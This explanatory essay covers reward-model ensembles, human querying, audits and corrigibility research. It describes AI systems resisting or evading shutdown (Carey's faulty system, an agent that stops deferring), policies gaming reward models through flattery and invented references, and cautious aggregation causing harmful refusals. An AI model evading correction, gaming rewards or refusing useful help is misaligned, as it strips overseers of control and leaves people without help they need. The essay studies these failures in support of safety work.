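Asking a human only when the models disagree reduces the total loss by almost two thirds compared with asking the same number of questions at random, so disagreement does pick out the right items here. But asking about every item reduces the loss further. Skipping the unanimous items would be better only if a wrong action did less harm than asking 11 questions. That may be true of a clumsy summary, but not of a large payment to the wrong account.

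### Auditing the unanimous cases

A developer who can't ask humans about every case can have them check a random sample of the cases where all the models agree. If they find no errors in n cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among all such cases is below about 3/n, which is about 1% for a sample of 300.

If a wrong action is as bad as asking 100 questions, as assumed above, 300 clean checks are barely enough to show that proceeding is no worse than asking. If it were as bad as asking 10,000, the error rate would have to be below 0.01%, which would take the developer about 30,000 clean checks to show. Audits are therefore practical for moderate harms but a weak defence against rare disasters.

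The bound also applies only to the kind of outputs the developer sampled. Suppose one unanimous answer in 1,000 contains a convincing but invented reference, which every reward model scores highly. An audit of 300 unanimous answers has a 74% chance of finding none. If training then rewards the policy for such references until one answer in five has them, the bound from the old audit no longer holds, even though the reward models haven't changed and still agree.

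Audits therefore have to continue as the policy changes. Suppose the system checks one in 20 unanimous cases, and the error rate among them jumps from nearly zero to 9%. On average, an audit will first catch an error after about 220 cases, by which time about 19 wrong actions will have gone through. Checking one case in five would reduce that number to four. The developer can set the audit rate based on how many wrong actions would be tolerable before one is caught.

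### Why an uncertain agent would accept correction

So far the developer has decided when the system asks, but a more ambitious proposal is to build an agent that has its own reason to consult people and accept their verdict. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this idea using a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

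For example, the robot might give an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is real, and so allows the good action and stops the bad one, waiting is worth 6. The robot therefore gains 4 over acting immediately by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and strictly better when the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result.

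People make mistakes, which reduces the value of waiting. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting in this example is worth 6 − 10e, which exceeds 2 only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 1%. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

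If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × P(correction)

Here s measures how much more readily the human permits an action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term with σ² favours waiting. If a developer took σ from the spread of a reward ensemble, members that all made the same mistake would give a small σ, and the agent would have little reason to wait even though it needed correction. Exaggerating the uncertainty also has a drawback, because an agent that is too unsure achieves little. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

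### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a system's incentive to defer to a human. In one of the paper's games, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a fact about the human's values that the system doesn't know. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates the two values as 2 and 54. This system is still uncertain about the human's values and can learn about them from the human's instructions. But both values are greater than 1, so it prefers the risky action whichever is right, and an order to shut down can't change its decision.

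In 5% of games, the system is faulty and the action is harmful, and the human loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Nobody can gain more than 2 in any game, so the human does worse on average than if the system didn't exist. The theorem about deference doesn't apply because it assumes the system's beliefs about the human's values are correct. Agreement within a reward ensemble can have the same effect. The members may differ about how much brevity matters while all rewarding invented references, and uncertainty about brevity won't lead the system to ask about the references.

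Carey's alternative is to program the system to obey a shutdown order regardless of its calculations. In the same game, the human can then gain 0.9 on average. A faulty system may still avoid situations where the order would reach it, if it can. Compensating the system for the reward it loses by shutting down doesn't reliably help, because even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is then enough to make the system avoid it. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small module that people can verify, instead of on the whole system being free of errors.

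*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) strengthens the case for a separate mechanism. It proves that, for a broad class of problems, no agent that maximises a single reward can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction at once. It proposes separate safety rewards that take absolute priority over the task reward. A simple counterpart for a system with a reward ensemble would be a fixed list of actions, such as deleting data or sending money, that always need a person's approval, however closely the scores agree.

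### When the agent has learned enough

Even a correctly programmed agent may stop deferring to a human. If it defers only because the human knows something it doesn't, it has no reason to continue once it has learned everything the human's behaviour can teach it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection against the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which favours agents that are uncertain about human preferences. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI may be willing to learn more about the colour, but it is already certain that it should make paperclips.

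Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

An agent that has really learned what people value no longer needs correction, but relying on this makes safety depend on the agent having learned the right values, and a human check is most useful when it hasn't. The disagreement is therefore largely about misspecification. People who expect to find a learning method that ends at the right values can accept an agent that gradually stops asking, while those who doubt that any method will do so want an off switch that works even if the agent has learned the wrong values.

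Reward ensembles give the doubters some support. In the earlier example of raters who give flattery a half-point bonus, suppose the spread between ensemble members is 5/√n after n comparisons. A system that queries a human whenever the spread is above 0.1 will stop doing so after 2,500 comparisons, even though the half-point error remains.

### Asking someone who makes the same mistake

Asking a human helps only if that person can see the problem. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that simply copied the opening sentences of articles. Ziegler and colleagues blamed this on raters who were short of time and favoured copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. If a system asked the same raters about a copied summary, they would probably approve it. If the system then trained on their answer,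 its reward models would agree even more closely on the mistake.

Asking better-informed people costs more but can be worth it. Suppose that an ordinary rater costs 1 and notices 30% of wrong actions, while a specialist with time to check costs 5 and notices 90%. With a wrong action still costing 100, the average saving after paying for the question is:

| Chance that the action is wrong | Ordinary rater | Specialist |
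|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| 5% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 9% | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 5 | 13 |

The specialist is the better choice once the chance of error passes about 7%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes several methods that choose both what to ask and whom to ask, sending each question to the annotator whose expertise should be most useful. These methods need some evidence of who is reliable on which subject, and agreement among annotators can't provide it if they all share a bias.

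Inattentive auditors also weaken the bound from random checks. If they notice only 30% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors put the upper bound on the true error rate at about 3.3%, not 1%. A developer can estimate how many errors auditors miss by planting answers with known faults among the ones they review, but only for kinds of fault the developer already knows about.

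## Acting cautiously when the models disagree

A system can't always ask a person, and training produces too many outputs for people to check. The alternative is conservative aggregation, which combines the scores of an ensemble's members so that disagreement lowers the result. A policy that seeks high combined scores should then avoid outputs that the ensemble can't score reliably. This depends on the fifth premise, that agreement and disagreement mean the same thing on the outputs an optimiser selects as on ordinary ones.

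### Three ways to combine five scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules. The plain average ignores disagreement. The minimum is the lowest score that any member gives, so a bad output can't score well unless every member overrates it. The third rule subtracts a penalty from the average:

combined score = average − λ × variance

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the rules applied to three answers to one prompt, with λ at 0.5, the value that worked best in the best-of-n experiments. The scores are already centred.

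| Answer | Members' scores | Average | Variance | Minimum | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | −1 |
| B | 0.8 from all five | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 from all five | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If only A and B are available, a system that uses the average picks A, and a system that uses either cautious rule picks B. Caution is right if the fifth member's low score reflects a real fault, such as an invented reference, and A is truly worth −3. If the fifth member is wrong, A is worth 2. A is the better choice if the probability that the fifth member is wrong is above 76%, since 0.76 × 2 − 0.24 × 3 = 0.8. Using the average amounts to assuming a probability of 80%, because it weights all five members equally. That is too high if the four agreeing members share a pretrained model and the fifth comes from a different one.

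Now suppose that C is the worst of the three answers, a flattering one that is truly worth −5. All three rules give it the highest score. Increasing λ doesn't help, because the variance it multiplies is zero. The error here is the shared error from the earlier decomposition, which cancels out of the spread.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single principle. They imagine an adversary who replaces the distribution of the members' scores, p, with a less favourable one, Q, but pays a price for moving away from p:

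cautious score = lowest possible value of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)]

The solution is −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)), where r is each member's score. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing anything, and the result is the average. When β is close to zero, changes carry almost no penalty, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. If p is a bell curve, the result is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

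The scores for answer A don't form a bell curve, so for A the variance rule is only an approximation:

| β | Exact cautious score for A | Average − variance / (2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 | −2.68 | −9.00 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives A a score of −9, although no member scored it below −3. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify that score. They still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because one can infer very little from a handful of scores about the shape of a distribution beyond its average and variance.

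The principle doesn't establish that a system should be cautious. Hahami and colleagues use a Bayesian argument to derive a second formula, which differs only in its signs and raises the score when uncertainty is higher. With β at 1, A would score 1.78 and beat B. A developer who prefers the cautious formula needs a separate reason, and the usual one is that the policy will exploit whatever the reward models overrate. The choice of formula doesn't affect answer C, which scores 3 under both for every value of β.

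### Simulated preferences and real ones

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setting where they had defined the true reward and could therefore measure it. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled the better answer in each pair, and they trained much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on these labels. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

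In best-of-n sampling, all three rules beat single reward models, raising true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimisation, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not, even with 12,500 draws per prompt.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final quality suffered. The variance penalty also limited disagreement, as intended. With noisy labels, disagreement on the policy's outputs grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the models' average reward, but only by about 20% when it was trained with the penalty.

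These are strong results for caution, but Eisenstein and colleagues reported "more negative conclusions" with human preferences. In their best-of-n experiments, the rules performed similarly, and averaging the scores was usually best or close to it. Taking the minimum score was worse than the alternatives overall. Cautious rules did slightly better only when small reward models scored Reddit summaries, where the researchers suspect that high variance was a bigger problem.

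The kind of noise probably explains part of this. If 25% of labels are reversed at random, an answer that should win 88% of comparisons wins 69%. The gap between good and bad answers shrinks, but random reversals don't teach the reward models to prefer long or flattering answers. But human mistakes often lean in one direction, and Eisenstein and colleagues found faults that every ensemble member shared.

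The length of training may matter too. Coste and colleagues measured reward and KL divergence as each policy trained. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. They note that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have learned the highest-scoring behaviour available at that KL divergence from its starting point, so it may not have learned the worst exploits either.

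### Moving less where the scores are uncertain

Disagreement can also limit how far training changes a policy. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) begins with a correct answer to the question of who created Superman. Ten reward models with identical training settings gave that answer widely differing scores. Across four sets of test questions, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer averaged more than 4. The gap between the scores for preferred and rejected answers also varied, so arbitrary constants added to each model's scores can't explain all of the spread. The ten models are small scoring layers on one frozen language model, so they share its biases, although Banerjee and Gopalan call them independent.

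In ordinary reinforcement learning, the KL penalty weights all responses equally. Banerjee and Gopalan multiply it by the variance of the reward models' scores for each response, so the penalty for changing a response's probability is larger when its reward is uncertain. With the penalty's coefficient at 1, the penalty for making a response 2.7 times as likely is half a point if the variance is 0.5, and four points if it is 4.

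Training can leave a policy worse than it started. A simplified version of this method provably makes that no more likely than training that ignores variance. In one example with three possible responses, taking account of variance reduced the risk from 39% to 0.15%. The proof assumes that each score equals the true reward plus a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to the errors on other responses. This assumption fails if flattering answers all receive scores that are too high.

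Experiments with GPT-2, a small and old language model, gave mixed evidence on whether this safety lowers average reward. In the 2024 version, a larger reward model gave the starting policy an average of 0.19. Ordinary training raised this to 0.34, and variance-aware training only to 0.22, though with much less variation between runs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) repeated the comparison with 80 policies of each kind and found no significant difference in average reward. With ordinary training, 29% of policies did worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% with variance-aware training.

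The 2025 paper also reports lower risk for two newer language models, with Gemini and DeepSeek models as judges. In those tests a judge gave each response a range of scores, and the researchers defined the true reward as the middle of that range. This definition made the scores unbiased, so the tests couldn't show what happens when a judge is wrong.

### The atmosphere doesn't look for mistakes

Unlike climate models' errors, reward models' errors can change the thing being assessed. Climate models that all overestimate rainfall in Spain don't cause more rain to fall there. Their errors on future climates may be large, but nothing in the atmosphere selects the climates on which those errors are largest. A policy's outputs, however, are selected for high scores, so its answers become more flattering if every reward model overrates flattery. Eisenstein and colleagues call this a "semi-adversarial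 dynamic". It can happen without any intention on the policy's part, since picking the highest-scoring of many outputs is enough.

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much harm picking the highest score can do. Suppose a system draws K answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest average score from the ensemble. Let e₁ to e_K be the errors in those averages, where the errors average zero over ordinary answers and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. The system can't overstate the quality of its chosen answer by more than the largest of the K errors, so the calculation needs an upper bound on that error.

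1. For any positive number t, the expected largest error is at most (1/t) × ln(expected value of e^(t × largest error)). This is Jensen's inequality.
2. The exponential of the largest error is one of the K exponentials, so it is no greater than their sum.
3. Each of the K exponentials has an expected value of at most e^(t²v/2), by the assumption about large errors.
4. The expected largest error is therefore at most (1/t) × ln(K × e^(t²v/2)), which equals (ln K)/t + tv/2.
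5. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln K / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

With v equal to 1, the limit grows slowly:

| Answers drawn, K | Upper limit on overstatement | Actual average if all answers are equally good and errors are independent bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Increasing the number of draws from 10 to 1,000 raises the limit by only 73%. The variance v matters more. In the earlier comparison of two ensembles, the average had an error variance of 0.84 when the members shared most of their error and 0.28 when most of the error was specific to each member. With 1,000 draws, the second ensemble's limit is about 2.0, the same as the first's with only 10.

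The loss from choosing badly can be up to twice the limit, because the system may overrate the answer it picks and underrate the best one. The loss is usually much smaller in practice. When Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of draws, with answers that really differed in quality, the average loss never exceeded 12% of its limit.

### How training breaks the limit

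The assumption about large errors is stronger than it looks. Suppose that 2% of a policy's answers are flattering, that every reward model overrates those by one point, and that there are no other errors. After centring, the errors have a variance of 0.02. Setting v to 0.02 gives a limit of 0.42 on the average largest error in 100 draws. But 87% of 100-draw batches contain at least one flattering answer, and the largest error actually averages 0.85. Rare, large errors need a v larger than their variance, in this case about 0.12.

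Reinforcement learning creates a different problem because it changes the population of answers. Before training, a single answer from this policy is neither overrated nor underrated on average, and the limit for one draw is zero. If the policy learns to flatter 90% of the time, a single answer is overrated by 0.88 points on average. The developer then needs new measurements, as with audits. The fifth premise therefore fails for shared errors even under modest optimisation, and it fails badly once the policy learns from the scores.

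### Does caution choose better answers?

In August 2026 Afrin and Shihab published a direct comparison of six rules. It used the earlier test with five judges and 120 maths problems, 44 of which had at least one correct candidate solution.

| Rule | Problems with a correct solution selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, a method that tries to model shared causes of error | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
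| Minimum | 13 |
| Average minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors are related | 13 |

The cautious rules beat the average by one problem in 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of them except the weighted rule did worse than the average on another measure, the gap between a selected solution's score and its real quality.

This comparison is only weak evidence for or against caution. The model that wrote the solutions was very small and got only about 3% of them right, so the judges were usually choosing among wrong solutions. All the problems also came from one dataset. A stronger generator, or a task on which judges make more varied mistakes, might reveal differences between the rules for combining scores. But together with the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, the comparison suggests that a developer will usually gain more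 from a better or more varied ensemble than from a more cautious rule.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another signal might expose answer C if disagreement can't. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise answers that are unlike the policy's ordinary ones. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and its prediction error becomes the penalty. The method needs only one reward model, and it can lower the score of an unusual answer even if every member of an ensemble would overrate it.

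They tested it on three sets of reasoning problems, with up to 512 answers per problem, after training the small network only on the first set:

| Problems | Reward model alone, best and final accuracy | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
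| Varied hard tasks (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The first figure in each pair is the accuracy at the best number of draws, and the second is the accuracy at 512 draws. Caution prevented most of the decline on school maths. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it picked the most typical answer without using the reward model.

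That is a reason to doubt the reward model, and also to doubt how far the method generalises. Correct solutions to these problems tend to follow a standard format, so typical solutions are more likely to be right. But a flattering answer may also be typical, especially after training has made flattery common, and in that case neither disagreement nor unfamiliarity would help detect it.

### What a guarantee requires

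Caution can come with a proof. Let q(y) be the true quality of an answer y, and let L(y) be a cautious score that never exceeds it. Suppose that the system also has a default action d whose value it knows, so that L(d) = q(d). If the system chooses the answer y* with the highest cautious score, then

q(y*) ≥ L(y*) ≥ L(d) = q(d)

The choice is at least as good as the default. By the same reasoning, it is worse than the best available answer by at most the difference between that answer's true quality and its cautious score. The cautious score should therefore be low for bad answers but close to the true quality of good ones. Yu and colleagues also state this requirement.

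The proof fails if L can exceed q. For answer C, the minimum (L) is 3 and the true value (q) is −5, so the system chooses C over any default worth less than 3, including defaults that are better than C.

A valid lower bound is much easier to get in the standard setting for such proofs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a choice between options on the basis of past trials, where some options have few trials. If results have a standard deviation of 1, an option with 4 trials and an average of 2.0 has a 95% lower bound of about 0.8, while one with 400 trials and an average of 1.5 has a lower bound of about 1.4, so the cautious choice is the second. An agent that can still experiment would instead add the margin to the average, which leads it to try the option it knows least about, much as the previous section's methods sent the most disputed outputs to a person.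 In both cases the margin comes from the number of trials and a known source of noise, whereas the spread of a reward ensemble has no such link to the size of its error.

Proofs for ensembles have to assume that link. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the minimum over an ensemble as the worst-case reward and treats each member as an independent estimate of the true reward. If five members err independently and are equally likely to be too high or too low, the minimum is too high only when all five overrate the answer, which happens once in 32 times. If the truth is instead like one more member, as in the exchangeable reading, the minimum is too high once in six times. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum makes overrating more likely. Among 16 equally good answers with unrelated errors, the chosen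 answer is overrated 40% of the time in the independent case and 95% of the time in the exchangeable one.

### A robot that meets lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a system that obtains its uncertainty in a more principled way. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice forgot to account for, and it may drive straight through if it takes her reward function literally.

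The robot in the paper treats the reward function Alice chose as evidence about what she wants, assuming that it works well on the maps she had in mind. A function that penalises lava and one that rewards it would both have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so both are plausible and the robot remains uncertain about the value of lava. An ensemble trained on Alice's maps might well agree on some arbitrary value, as the ensemble did in the example of accuracy and confident tone.

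The robot then draws a sample of plausible reward functions and takes the path with the best worst case. Suppose the short path crosses one square of lava and is worth 6 plus the value of that square, which is −10, 0 or 5 depending on the sampled reward function. Its worst case is −4. A detour over dirt is worth 2 whatever the value of lava, so the robot takes the detour.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because reward functions also contain arbitrary constants. Take two actions and two sampled reward functions:

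| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Worst case for action 1 | Worst case for action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards as given | 5 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Relative to action 2 | 2 and −1 | 0 and 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Relative to action 1 | 0 and 0 | −2 and 1 | 0 | −2 |

The robot picks action 2 in the first two rows and action 1 in the third, although the differences between the actions under each reward function are the same in every row. The reference action always has a worst case of zero, so the robot defaults to it unless some alternative is better under every sampled function.

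Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several references. When the reference is the robot's initial state, the robot tends to stay where it is if it is very unsure. In their tests, it did better when the reference was the average conditions of Alice's training maps, which led it to look for routes like those she had planned for. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the best choice of reference to depend on the situation.

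In simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The advantage persisted when they had no label for lava and saw only raw sensor readings. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't work well unless the reward functions the robot considers possible include one close to the true one. If none of them can penalise lava, the worst case over a thousand samples won't penalise it either. They also assume that Alice's errors are random, and leave systematic mistakes to later work.

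### The costs of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as the "giant pot of gold" that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. In the example above, if the strange square is worth 5, the short path is worth 11 and the detour gives up 9 points. The researchers expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions as well as plan cautiously. Asking would let this robot find out what the square is worth.

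An ensemble may disagree about a new proof or an unusual but apt piece of advice only because it lies far from the training data. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original, for blocking better answers that are only slightly unusual. Caution probably rules out more good answers as policies improve, since more of their best answers will be unlike anything the raters saw.

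Refusing to answer can also do harm, and conservative aggregation can hide that harm. Refusals resemble one another, so reward models may score them consistently. Suppose that five members give a useful medical answer 5, 4, 2, 0 and −1, and all give a refusal 0. The useful answer has an average of 2 and a variance of 5.2. With λ at 0.5, its combined score is 2 − 0.5 × 5.2 = −0.6, which is below the refusal's 0, so the system refuses. A policy trained on such scores could learn to refuse whenever a subject is difficult, because the members differ most on difficult subjects.

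Whether refusing is safe depends on its consequences. Suppose a person describes chest pain, and the system's answer has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20, so it is worth 7 on average. Refusing is worth −5, because the person loses time before getting help. A system following a worst-case rule compares −20 with −5 and refuses, which is 12 worse on average than answering. If the developer had set the value of every refusal to zero, the scores would not show the harm from the delay.

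Waiting for a person can also be harmful. A system that pauses before deleting files usually delays its user by a few minutes, and the files are still there. A car that stops because its reward models disagree may be safe in a car park but in serious danger on a motorway. Doing nothing is a suitable default only where someone has checked what happens next, so developers need to set a separate default for each kind of task. For the person with chest pain, the default might be to tell them immediately to call an ambulance.
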